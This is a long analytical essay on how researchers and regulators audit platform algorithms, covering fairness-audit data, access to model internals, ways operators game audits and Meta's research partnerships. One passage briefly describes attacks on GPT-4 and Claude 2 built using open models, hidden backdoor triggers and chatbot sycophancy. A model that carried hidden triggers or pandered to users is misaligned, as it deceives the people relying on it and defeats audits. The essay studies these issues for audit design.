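Internal experiments can also change how outsiders' observations should be interpreted. In 2024 Taiwan ordered large platforms to verify the identity of all their advertisers, and fraudulent advertisements there decreased. But Meta's experiments showed that its algorithms sent the fraudulent advertisements to users in other countries instead, according to a Reuters investigation of internal documents, reprinted by Carrier Management (2025). A researcher who counted scam advertisements only in Taiwan would have correctly concluded that the rule worked there, but would have missed the effect on other countries.

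The same documents contain a 2022 analysis that found 70% of Meta's newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. A Meta spokesman told Reuters that the company routinely disables such accounts, some on the day people create them. Meta could tell from its enforcement records how many users saw the advertisements before it disabled the accounts.

Operators' knowledge is limited too, because their records mostly cover what happens on their own service. A company that sells hiring software may never learn whether the applicants it rejected would have done the job well. Similarly, the health score's makers needed medical records to see how sick people were. Answering some of the questions in the table requires both the operator's records and someone else's.

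### One skewed feed, two explanations

Suppose a 15-year-old called Ana donates a record of her feed. Of the 100 posts she saw one day, 60 were about dieting. A researcher wants to know whether the algorithm is pushing dieting at her or giving her what she asked for.

Now suppose the service chose those 100 posts from 1,000 that it could have shown her. Either of the following would produce exactly the feed she donated:

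| | Dieting posts available | Dieting posts shown | Other posts available | Other posts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Her choices are the cause** | 600 | 60 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| **The ranking is the cause** | 200 | 60 (30%) | 800 | 40 (5%) |

In the top row, Ana follows many dieting accounts, and the service shows her one post in ten, whatever the subject. In the bottom row, most of the posts she could have seen are not about dieting, but the service is six times as likely to show her a dieting post as any other. Researchers who have only the donated feed cannot distinguish these cases, even if they collect a thousand more feeds like it.

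A *candidate list* would separate them. This is a log of every post the service considered for her, showing which ones it displayed. Services do build such lists. X gathers a pool of posts before ranking them, and YouTube uses one model to select hundreds of possible videos and another to rank them, as Rieder and Hofmann (2020) describe in *Towards platform observability*. An outsider can rebuild part of the list by looking up the accounts Ana follows, but this works poorly when the service also draws on accounts she doesn't follow.

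Even the candidate list explains only that day's ranking. Ana may follow so many dieting accounts because the service recommended them last spring, or the ranking may favour dieting posts because she lingered over a few last week. To measure the algorithm's effect over time, someone would have to randomly assign similar users to either the usual feed or one that ignores their past behaviour, then compare the two groups months later. The operator can do this with a million people, while outside teams have managed a few thousand for a few weeks.

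Rieder and Hofmann doubt that the two causes can ever be separated cleanly, because users' actions supply the data that the models learn from, the models change what users do, and the people who post adapt to both. They are probably right, and it would be a mistake to expect a single percentage for the algorithm's share of the blame. But the candidate list would still be worth having, because if the ranking makes a dieting post six times as likely to reach a 15-year-old, the company can change that, however it came about.

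### How much data a fairness audit needs

Operators seldom hand over complete records, and privacy is often a good reason not to. They may instead offer totals, a small sample, or artificial data that resembles the original. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) tested whether an auditor could still get the right answer from these data.

They used two public datasets, one on about 26,000 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia and another on about 222,000 low-income residents of New York State. They trained a model on 70% of each dataset to predict who would reoffend in Georgia and who had public health insurance in New York. Because they had built the models themselves, they knew what an auditor ought to find. They audited the models on the remaining 30% of the data, measuring the gap between racial groups. Then they damaged the audit data in various ways, measured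 the gap again, and checked whether the new estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval from the undamaged data.

Totals worked surprisingly well. An auditor can calculate many measures of fairness from a *confusion matrix*, a small table that counts a system's right and wrong predictions for each group. To protect individuals, Zaccour and colleagues added random noise to these counts, a technique called differential privacy. With the full audit data and a moderate amount of noise, every estimate stayed within the interval. With only 1,000 people and the same noise, between 8% and 63% of estimates stayed within it, depending on the case, though the errors were still unlikely to change an auditor's conclusion. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only confusion matrices when it investigated the tax administration's software for detecting childcare benefit fraud, and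 its analysis became evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government.

Records on individuals allow many more kinds of analysis, but they can also mislead:

- **Small samples.** In the parole data, the model labelled black people as future reoffenders 7 percentage points more often than white people. With a sample of 1,000, more than 10% of the estimates pointed the other way. With 500, a quarter did.
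- **Missing variables.** When the auditor had to query the model with incomplete records, the loss of a single important variable could hide a large gap.
- **Uneven gaps in the records.** In the simulations where auditors had the model's predictions, deleting just 1% of the values for the disadvantaged group pushed 28% of estimates outside the interval, on average.
- **Synthetic data.** Computer-generated records were the worst substitute. Where the true gap was large, fewer than 1% of estimates fell within the interval. One well-known generator, PrivBayes, produced data that suggested equal treatment whatever the real gap was.

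An auditor can see that a sample is small but usually can't see that a variable is missing, because the operator doesn't publish the full list. Missing variables and synthetic data tended to make large gaps look smaller, so a company could hand over data in good faith and receive a better verdict than it deserved.

Zaccour and colleagues also simulated an auditor who had no access to the model's predictions and had to build a copy of it. That can work, but in the parole case the auditor would have needed about 160% more data to get similarly reliable results, and the auditor would need to know how the operator had set up the model.

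The simulated auditor had favourable conditions: it knew everyone's race and what had really happened to them, examined a system that only answers yes or no, and faced one kind of damage at a time. The database researcher who wants to test hiring software would probably lack most of these advantages. Still, the results suggest a modest first request, which is that operators publish noisy counts for each group. These counts would reveal no code and almost nothing about any individual, and would let outsiders check for large gaps, though not explain them.

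### Whether outsiders need to see inside

For AI models such as chatbots, some researchers want much more than data. Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor with only black-box access cannot do a rigorous job. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter.
2. The failures that escape ordinary tests, such as a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour, are the ones that guessing tends to miss.
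3. Access to the model's internals supports searches that don't depend on guessing.
4. So audits that need to be rigorous should include such access.

The third step depends on technical methods that have no real black-box equivalent. An auditor with access to a model's internals can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on the commercial models GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using openly available models, and then found that the attacks also worked on the closed ones. An auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether dangerous abilities that the developer tried to remove come back.

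Casper and colleagues give the example of *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to pander to its user's views. A black-box auditor can collect hundreds of conversations with conservatives and liberals and report no difference, but the next conversation might show one. If the auditor could look inside and found no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal activity, that would be much stronger evidence that it doesn't pander on politics. (The methods for reading internal activity are imperfect, as the paper acknowledges.)

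They also want outside-the-box access, which includes documentation and internal test results, because these materials can show where the developer cut corners and which tests are still worth running. An auditor who has both old and new versions of a model can also check whether a repair worked.

Companies object that their models might leak. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could test a model on the developer's servers without copying it, or work on site under confidentiality agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely handle secrets.

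Cen and Alur think black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it is the weakest kind of access that still produces evidence about the actual system. The same training data can produce many different models, so an auditor can't learn how the finished model behaves by inspecting the data. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, which shows what happens in a crash even if you never open the bonnet. Black-box testing also exposes few trade secrets, and the same test works on competing products and on next year's version.

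Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access often isn't enough, particularly when a court needs to know what the developer intended, and Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful. The evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim. Matched applications are enough to show that hiring software ranks older applicants lower, and the model's internals would add little. But no number of queries can show that a chatbot will never help someone build a weapon. Answering the question about Ana's feed requires the log of what the service could have shown her, because neither queries nor internals would settle it.

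Casper and colleagues also base their case on a survey of techniques. A more direct test would give one team black-box access to a commercial system and another team access to the same system's internals, then count the serious faults each team found.

Black-box audits reliably show how a system would behave in practice only if the system treats the auditor like anyone else. Cen and Alur write that the results of these audits "are guaranteed to be faithful" to that behavior, a claim that later work contradicts.

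### How to pass an audit without behaving well

Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. Other software can likewise behave better during an audit if its operator can tell which queries come from the auditor. This is often easy, because regulators usually announce an audit in advance, and a researcher may send hundreds of nearly identical applications from one account.

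The operator then has to change very few answers to pass the audit. Suppose an auditor submits 400 test applications, half from older people. The software recommends 60 of the 200 younger applicants (30%) and 40 of the 200 older ones (20%), and the auditor tolerates a gap of no more than 5 percentage points. If the operator changes ten rejections of older applicants to recommendations, their rate rises to 25% and the software passes, even though it treats real applicants the same as before.

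Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) prove a general rule in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*. The number of answers an operator must change is at least

(true gap − tolerated gap) × size of the smaller group.

In the example, this is (0.10 − 0.05) × 200 = 10. If only 40 of the 400 applications had come from older people, it would have been (0.10 − 0.05) × 40 = 2. An audit that includes few members of the disadvantaged group is therefore imprecise and easy to manipulate.

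An obvious defence is to include some queries to which the auditor already knows the honest answer, perhaps from having submitted them earlier through an ordinary account. If the operator changes m of n answers and cannot recognise the k check queries, the chance of catching at least one change is

1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ.

If ten of 400 answers have been changed, the chance of finding at least one of them in 20 checks is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. With 100 checks, the chance rises to about 92%, but collecting that many honest answers takes time and money.

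Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit queries in a much longer list. The operator has to answer every query and commit to the answers. The auditor then uses a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval to look up the answers it wants without revealing which ones they are. To cheat, the operator must falsify many more answers, which makes the cheating easier to detect. But the operator has to take part in the procedure, so the method is better suited to regulators who can require this than to academics.

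In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study an auditor who collects examples with known correct answers and becomes suspicious if the system suddenly gets too many of them wrong. The researchers prove that this defence fails if the operator knows what the auditor expects, because the operator can then choose answers that look both fair and honest. A public test set is therefore a poor safeguard. Private examples work better, but in the experiments operators could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Giving the auditor up to 5,000 examples eliminated the hidden gap in only one of the four cases they plotted, where the task was to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph was smiling.

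That task has a clear right answer, so false answers stand out. In hiring, reasonable employers disagree about whom to interview, and an operator can justify almost any single decision, so auditors of hiring software should expect false answers to be hard to spot.

Other researchers have designed mathematical proofs or special hardware to guarantee that a system gave its real answers. These offer stronger protection but generally require the operator's help or trust in the hardware's maker. Auditors can also cheat. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers an operator that colludes with an auditor, who then reports false results to the other auditors. The honest auditors defend against this by comparing each new report with the same auditor's earlier ones.

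In at least one documented case, a company managed what its observers saw. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, to judge how well Meta dealt with scams. According to documents that Reuters reviewed, Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Ad Library users in Japan searched for most. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. Staff wrote that the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within months the searches found fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and a prominent legislator praised the improvement. Japan did not impose the identity checks that Meta had feared, and Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook".

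Meta's spokesman replied that the removals were not misleading, because the company took the advertisements off its platforms as well as out of the library. Some users therefore did benefit, as they would not from a falsified audit. But once Meta had cleaned up those particular results, the searches were no longer a useful sample of what was on the platform.

Research can go wrong even when there is no proof that a company meant to deceive. Facebook changed its algorithm without giving notice during a study of political polarisation on the platform in 2020. In an earlier data-sharing programme, academics found errors in the data Facebook had given them, which undermined work they had already published.

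Academics who cannot impose a protocol on anyone can probably best protect their measurements by making them hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Donated records help because an operator that doesn't know who the donors are can improve the donors' feeds only by improving everyone's. By contrast, when a company builds a tool for observers, it can see exactly what they are looking for.

### How voluntary access shrank

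Twitter's free interface for researchers was unusually generous. Approved academics could retrieve 10 million tweets a month and search the full archive, according to Computing's *Twitter confirms*. The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023) reported that free access ended in February 2023, under Elon Musk's ownership, and that paid tiers followed in March. By that December, $100 a month bought 10,000 tweets, a thousandth of the old allowance.

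That price comes from CJR's *Q&A* (2023), a *Columbia Journalism Review* interview with Josephine Lukito of the University of Texas. She had worked on a survey of 167 affected researchers for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. It found that more than 100 of their projects had been cancelled, halted or moved to other platforms. The change also disrupted Botometer, an Indiana University tool for detecting automated accounts, which Musk had cited. Lukito said that researchers who paid for the new access got too few posts to generalize from. Because the survey covered researchers affected by the change, it doesn't show what share of all Twitter research stopped.

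On 14 August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which tracked public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had bought the tool in 2016 and made it free. The tool became awkward for the company in 2020, when the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose used it to publish a daily list of the American pages whose links drew the most engagement. Partisan outlets and right-wing commentators regularly dominated the list. More than 170 people and organisations, including CrowdTangle's former chief executive, signed a letter asking Meta to keep the tool running until January 2025, after the American election.

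Meta gave a different reason for the closure. Its *CrowdTangle* (2024) describes the replacement, the Meta Content Library, as a way to meet new regulatory requirements and the company's privacy and security standards. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that CrowdTangle gave a poor idea of what was going viral because it could not measure how many people saw a post. The new library fixes this by counting views, and it also covers comments and short videos, as CJR's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* (2024) acknowledges. But the same investigation found that the library had fewer features than CrowdTangle on eleven key topics. At the time, it restricted exports and could not track how a post performed over time.

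The larger loss was that fewer people could look at the data. Tens of thousands of people had used CrowdTangle, but only "several hundred" researchers had reportedly got into the new library, according to Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool*. Most journalists could not apply. One academic who tested the library said that a researcher without programming skills would need to hire a data scientist to use its more powerful version, while anybody could use CrowdTangle.

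Twitter's interface and CrowdTangle showed what people posted and how others responded, but not what any particular user saw or the posts the service had chosen from. Researchers could not have used either tool to explain Ana's feed. When the tools closed, researchers lost much of their ability to notice that something was spreading, but they had never had the records needed to explain why it spread.

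### Watching effects instead of opening the box

Rieder and Hofmann think the popular image of a "black box" that someone only has to open is misleading. Their criticism complicates the apparent case for outsiders demanding the code, the models and the logs.

Inspecting an algorithm from the inside may not reveal much. A spam filter learns from users how strongly each word is associated with unwanted mail. Every word in a message contributes a little to the result, so no single factor explains it. A platform's ranking is far more complicated. Its parts may be spread across many programs, and even in small companies staff can struggle to say where "the algorithm" is. By the time an inspector understood one version, the company would probably be running another. Disclosure rules also often lead organisations to produce documents for the inspector without changing what they do.

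They propose *observability*, by which they mean lasting conditions under which outsiders can study what a platform does to people and institutions. Researchers, journalists and regulators would have a continuous supply of data about activity on the platform, instead of inspecting it every few years. Germany already does something like this for petrol. Filling stations must report their prices to a public authority in real time, and anyone can see them through an app. People can notice that prices rise before every holiday without understanding how an oil company sets them. A similar feed from a video service might report each day what kinds of videos it recommended to teenagers, and how often.

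This suits algorithmic systems because they change after release, and it would catch some harms that nobody thought to test for. For large platforms, it seems a better first demand than source code, because X has published much of its code and outsiders still can't tell from it what any group of users saw.

Continuous observation is less convincing as a general alternative. Rieder and Hofmann write that their first goal is "to understand rather than to place blame", so observers need not separate the causes at the outset. But an applicant rejected by hiring software may want to place blame, and a company that has to repair the fault needs to know what caused it. Watching the effects of the health score could have shown that black patients were getting less help, but to fix the score, someone had to find out that it predicted costs instead of illness. Continuous observation also works badly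 for rare dangers. If a chatbot might one day give usable instructions for a weapon, it is better to search for that ability in advance than to wait for it to appear in the daily figures.

Even with observability, outsiders still depend on the operator, because it also holds the data on effects. In 2020 Rieder and Hofmann praised Twitter's new interface for academics as "a step in the right direction", but warned that the company could revoke it at any time, which it did a little over two years later. They concluded that access needs a binding legal framework and permanent centres with the money and skills to use it, since most existing projects were short-lived and "somewhat amateurish".

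## What makes an academic observer independent

The operator owns most of the records needed to explain a harm, so academics often have to work with the operator they are studying to see them. Working together makes harm easier to detect, but it weakens the claim that academics don't rely on the operator for money, permission or approval of their results.

Suppose the company behind the hiring software gives the database researcher a grant with no conditions, and she spends it on testing the software with résumés she wrote herself. She then relies on the company only for money. If the company instead lends her the records of 100,000 real applicants without paying her, provided that its lawyers can block her paper, she relies on it for data and permission to publish. In either case, she may also hope to work there one day.

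To judge how independent a study is, one has to ask who paid for it, who chose the question, who held the data, who could delay or stop publication, and who might employ the researchers next.

### When the company studies itself

Facebook's 2015 study in *Science*, which Lazer discussed, had almost no independence. Facebook employed the researchers and held the data, and scientists at technology companies generally need approval to publish, as Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) note in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. The study claimed to "conclusively establish" that users' own choices limited their exposure to opposing views more than the algorithm did.

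In *Why doesn't Science publish important methods info prominently?*, Hargittai (2015) objected that the study's 10 million users were an unusual group. Only 9% of adult American users stated a political affiliation on their profiles, and only 46% of those did so in a form the researchers could use, which leaves about 4%. People who announce their politics on Facebook probably treat political news differently from everyone else. The study also left out people who logged in on fewer than four days a week, about 30% of users. These percentages appeared only in the online supplement. A commenter, Dean Eckles, replied correctly that the first page of the article did say the users had reported their own ideology, but readers couldn't tell from it how few people do so.

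None of this shows that Facebook distorted the result, since a university team with the same sample would have had the same problem. But only Facebook could repeat the analysis with the missing users included. Hargittai disclosed that Facebook had funded some of her work, so company funding evidently doesn't always stop researchers from speaking out.

### The 2020 election study

Before the 2020 American election, researchers at Facebook (now Meta) approached Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University about studying the platform. Stroud and Tucker recruited 15 more academics. Lazer, who had feared that soon only Facebook's employees would be able to study Facebook, co-led one of the first papers. Meta put $20 million into the project but did not pay the academics, according to CJR's *Meta let researchers study whether it stokes polarization.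 The results were polarizing* (2023).

The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) sets out the terms on which academics worked with Meta. The academics proposed the questions and study designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Meta could not censor findings, and the lead academic authors had the final say over the text.

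The arrangement solved the sampling problem of 2015. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on all active adult users in the United States, 231 million a month. It estimated their politics with one of Facebook's internal models. 50.4% of what the median user saw came from people, pages and groups with similar politics, and 14.7% came from those with opposing politics.

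The team also changed the feeds of consenting users for three months, from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The experiment with a chronological feed had more than 20,000 participants on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram, and the one that reduced like-minded content had 23,377 on Facebook. These are the main Facebook results:

| Change to the feed | Effect on what people saw | Effect on attitudes and knowledge |
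|---|---|---|
| **Newest posts first** | 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources, 43% less uncivil content | No significant change in polarisation or political knowledge |
| **No reshared posts** | Less than half as much political news, 30.6% less content from untrustworthy sources | No significant change in polarisation; less knowledge of the news |
| **Fewer posts from like-minded sources** | 36.2% of content from such sources, against 53.7% in the control group | No measurable change on eight measures of attitudes |

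Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of the eight attitudes. A shift of that size would move someone in the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile, so any effect of the change was small. But most participants had used Facebook for years before the experiment, and the researchers couldn't determine what those years had done to them by changing their feeds for three months during a bitter election. The researchers also chose, for ethical reasons, to reduce like-minded content, and increasing it might have had a larger effect.

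### "Independence by permission"

Facebook (2020) invited Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the project and comment on it publicly. He spent more than 500 hours in meetings and held 41 interviews. He concluded that the work was rigorous and trustworthy but that the project was not a model for future collaborations, because the academics had "independence by permission" from Meta. He explained this conclusion to Justin Hendrix in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023).

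Meta paid for the research, and the academics never had the raw data on individual users. Wagner said that academics who work with a platform often become temporary employees, which gives them a salary and access to raw data. This group refused pay from Meta to protect its independence, but that made it rely more on Meta's staff, who handled the data while the academics checked the code and sometimes watched analyses run on a shared screen.

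They also relied on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. Academics on one paper asked for records of who followed whom, but Meta wouldn't provide them for individual users. After *Science* accepted the paper, one of the academics said it was a pity they hadn't had such data. A Meta researcher answered that they could have had some, and that another team on the project was using a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

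Meta also limited the questions the academics could study. Some wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarisation, but Meta allowed only changes that needed no new engineering. This may have counted as a practical reason under the agreement, but it meant the project could test only whether a simpler feed was better, and not whether Facebook could improve the feed by building something new.

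Finally, Meta influenced which results came out first. The project planned about 17 papers, and Meta's researchers suggested finishing the feed experiments early. They told Wagner that these experiments were probably the least likely to show large effects. The experiments were also the quickest to analyse and the most likely to get into a leading journal, and the academics agreed to the order. Other papers had to wait, including a broad account of how information moved through Facebook, which its lead author, an assistant professor, needed to get tenure. The first headlines therefore suggested, without anyone needing to suppress results, that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation.

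There is good evidence that Meta did not control the findings. Several of the academics were long-standing critics of the company, and they had final say over methods. One of the first four papers reported that 97% of the political news links that Meta's fact-checkers had rated false reached more conservatives than liberals. Meta might well have left that out if it had held a veto.

But permission can lapse. *The Politics of Social Media Research* (Hendrix and Barrett, 2024) reports that Meta had no plans to allow a similar project for the 2024 election.

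### Who tells the public what the results mean

The academics controlled their papers but not Meta's publicity. Clegg wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the experiments added to evidence showing little sign that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation or meaningfully affect political attitudes. He also wrote that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

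Meta wanted to publish this statement before the papers appeared. Stroud and Tucker objected strongly, and Meta waited. Some of the researchers then said publicly that Meta was overstating or misdescribing the findings, and Wagner and *Science* agreed with them. *Science* had titled its package "Wired to Split". Meta reportedly asked for a question mark at the end, but the journal refused.

Clegg's word "alone" matters because hardly anybody claims that Facebook by itself divided Americans, and evidence against that claim doesn't rule out that Facebook contributed. In a later study, the project paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election and again found almost no effect on polarisation. Meta called this consistent with the earlier results. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the study's lead authors, told NBC News that it "cannot say one way or the other" whether social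 media causes polarisation over a decade.

The academics had prepared for this by hiring their own publicity team and refusing to meet Meta's. But many people who saw the headline "So maybe Facebook didn't ruin politics" presumably read neither the papers nor the objections. These researchers were free to contradict Meta in public. Researchers who work with a company need that freedom because a duty to report includes helping the public understand the result.

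### A change in the algorithm during the experiment

The chronological-feed experiment compared a newest-first feed with Facebook's normal algorithm. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the algorithm was not normal for much of the study, because Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. Using another dataset from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views dropped by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

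The original paper had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes might matter:

1. Say the chronological feed shows 100 untrustworthy posts. The algorithmic feed then showed about 59 on average.
2. The drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured began on 3 November, so it covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days. A cut of 24% on those days lowers the average for the whole period by 24% × 51/91, or about 13%.
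3. Without the emergency changes, the algorithmic feed would have shown about 59 / 0.87, or 68 posts.

On these assumptions, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. The estimate could easily be wrong, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the public doesn't know exactly when most of the changes took effect. It also doesn't cover attitudes. If Facebook's usual feed was more inflammatory than the emergency one, leaving it might have changed people's attitudes more, but nobody has tested that.

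The researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and had warned in their paper that a different algorithm might give different results. They stood by their conclusions. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, thought the paper needed no correction, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The journal still published an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024), because another election was approaching and people were citing the paper.

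Whether Meta hid the changes is disputed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call them "secret" and compare them to fitting air filters on factories only while someone measures the pollution. Meta says it was open with the researchers about them. Courthouse News reports in *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* that Wagner told Thorp that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much. The comparison with air filters also suggests that Meta acted because of the study, but the disputed election gave it an obvious reason to act anyway.

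The academics had registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which limited what they could do with the results. But nothing obliged Meta to keep the algorithm the same or to list every change in the paper. Whatever an operator's motives, an observer who relies on it to run an experiment needs at least a dated log of what it changed.

Bagchi and colleagues got their data from Meta too, under a data-sharing agreement, but Meta did not fund, oversee or review their work. By contrast, the researchers who ran the seven-week experiment on X's feed wanted no company directly involved, according to PsyPost.

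| | Facebook's 2015 study | 2020 election study | Bagchi and colleagues | Seven-week experiment on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who paid?** | Facebook | Meta, except for the academics' time | A university, a foundation and a public funder | Not X |
| **Who chose the question?** | Facebook's staff | The academics, within Meta's limits | The researchers | The researchers |
| **Who held the data?** | Facebook | Meta | Meta supplied it | The researchers collected it |
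| **Could the company stop publication?** | Probably | No | No | No |

### How common ties to industry are

The 2020 study at least disclosed its arrangement. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They counted a tie if Meta, X, Google or Microsoft had funded or employed an author, or if an author had written papers with those companies' staff, within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover. They found ties in 49% of the articles, but readers could have learned of a tie from only 20%. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

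The 49% is less alarming than it sounds, because one author's tie is enough to count the whole article. Only 21% of the individual authors had one. If ties were spread at random, a paper with *n* authors would have at least one tied author with probability

1 − 0.79ⁿ,

which is already 51% for three authors and 61% for four. The definition is also broad. An author who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee counts, even if the new article is about Facebook and no company had anything to do with it.

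Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more articles in these journals almost always had a tie. Among the academics who edited the articles, 34% had ties, as did about 30% of the reviewers whose names the journals published. None of the editors' or reviewers' ties appeared in the published articles. The researchers estimate that only about one article in five was free of ties among its authors, editors and reviewers, though they had to assume that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 named ones.

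They may also have missed a great deal of company funding. When they compared editors' CVs with public records, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Their own declaration of interests is unusually detailed. It lists a Meta grant on which one of them was a senior participant without receiving money, and Microsoft's support for a research centre to which two of them belong.

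Ties to companies were also unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. That fits the worry that companies steer attention towards users' behaviour and away from their own products. It could also mean that researchers who study this sharing attract company money, or that their studies need the companies' data more. The survey can't separate these explanations.

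Much less is known outside social media. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite earlier research that suggests extensive industry influence in computer science. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) says that corporate AI research has outgrown public research in money and infrastructure. This makes O'Neil's point about companies hiring away skilled academics more serious for AI than for most subjects, since a researcher who can test a large language model usually has the skills to get a job at the company that built it.

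### How money can tilt a field without changing a result

Companies can influence research without corrupting anyone, by funding researchers whose honest methods tend to give answers that suit the company. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection".

Suppose 100 researchers study whether a video service harms teenagers. Half run short experiments, which rarely detect slow harms, and half follow teenagers for years. Each publishes one paper a year. The company then funds 20 of those who run short experiments, which lets each of them publish three papers a year. The field now produces 90 papers from short experiments and 50 from long studies, so the share of papers that tend to find no harm has risen from 50% to 64%. Nobody has changed a result, and no funded researcher has any reason to feel compromised. Something similar happened in cardiology, where drug companies supported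 scientists whose methods tended to show that certain heart drugs were safe, and many of those scientists became prominent.

A company can also restrict what researchers study by limiting the data it shares. Meta is working with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, to give four research teams data on teenage users. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the teams are not allowed to ask what those teenagers saw. Meta's internal research had found that "eating disorder adjacent" content made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. If Ana, the 15-year-old with the dieting posts, were in the new study, the researchers could not ask for the posts that might be harming her.

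It also matters who sets the standard of evidence since, as Rudner argued, somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough. The study that paid people to leave Facebook estimated that leaving reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the researchers had tested many outcomes, and correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.076, so they did not count the effect as significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's own researchers had accepted a benefit to users' well-being at a threshold of 0.1. The correction was good practice, since someone who tests 20 outcomes at 0.05 should expect one false positive, and it doesn't show that Meta influenced the academics. But readers who compare the two findings would be comparing different standards of proof.

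### What collaboration makes possible

Wagner thinks the academics could not have written their 2020 papers without Meta. With its help, they could change the feeds of tens of thousands of people and record exactly what those people saw, which outside teams can't do on that scale. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want a complete separation between companies and universities. They accept that collaboration gives academics data they couldn't otherwise get and helps companies apply what academics learn.

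This is a strong argument for allowing collaboration, and it gives some reason not to dismiss every study with a company's name on it. A precise null result from a company's data may well be more informative than an independent study too small to detect an effect.

The Meta 2020 US election studies don't make a strong case for relying on collaboration to monitor companies. The academics got access because Meta's staff approached them, and everyone on the team already had a connection with Social Science One, Meta's earlier data-sharing programme. The results took almost three years to appear, and six of the papers were out by May 2025, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). All six concerned one country and one election. The political scientist Kevin Munger goes further in his critique, *What did we learn about political communication from the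 Meta2020 partnership?*, arguing that regulators should make platforms disclose their own effects instead of waiting for academics.

Refusing the company's money is also harder for some people than for others. The 17 academics could draw on their universities for assistants and publicity, but Wagner said that many experts in other countries couldn't afford to work that way. If unpaid collaboration became the standard, only researchers at rich institutions could meet it, and they would probably go on studying mostly English-speaking users.

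### Dependence on governments, causes and careers

A researcher who takes no money from companies usually relies on government funding instead. Pierri and colleagues describe US cuts to funding for research on subjects such as misinformation, and say that political pressure and legal costs have led to whole research laboratories being dismantled. A government may also have reasons to dislike an audit, particularly of software it uses. A professor who lives on public grants may therefore be well placed to examine a video service but not the tax office's fraud detection.

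Researchers also have political views, and most people who study online harm care about it. That is no reason to exclude them, since concern is why many of them study it. The 2020 project included both critics of Facebook and company staff, and each side had reason to check the other's work. This probably protects against bias better than asking everyone to be neutral.

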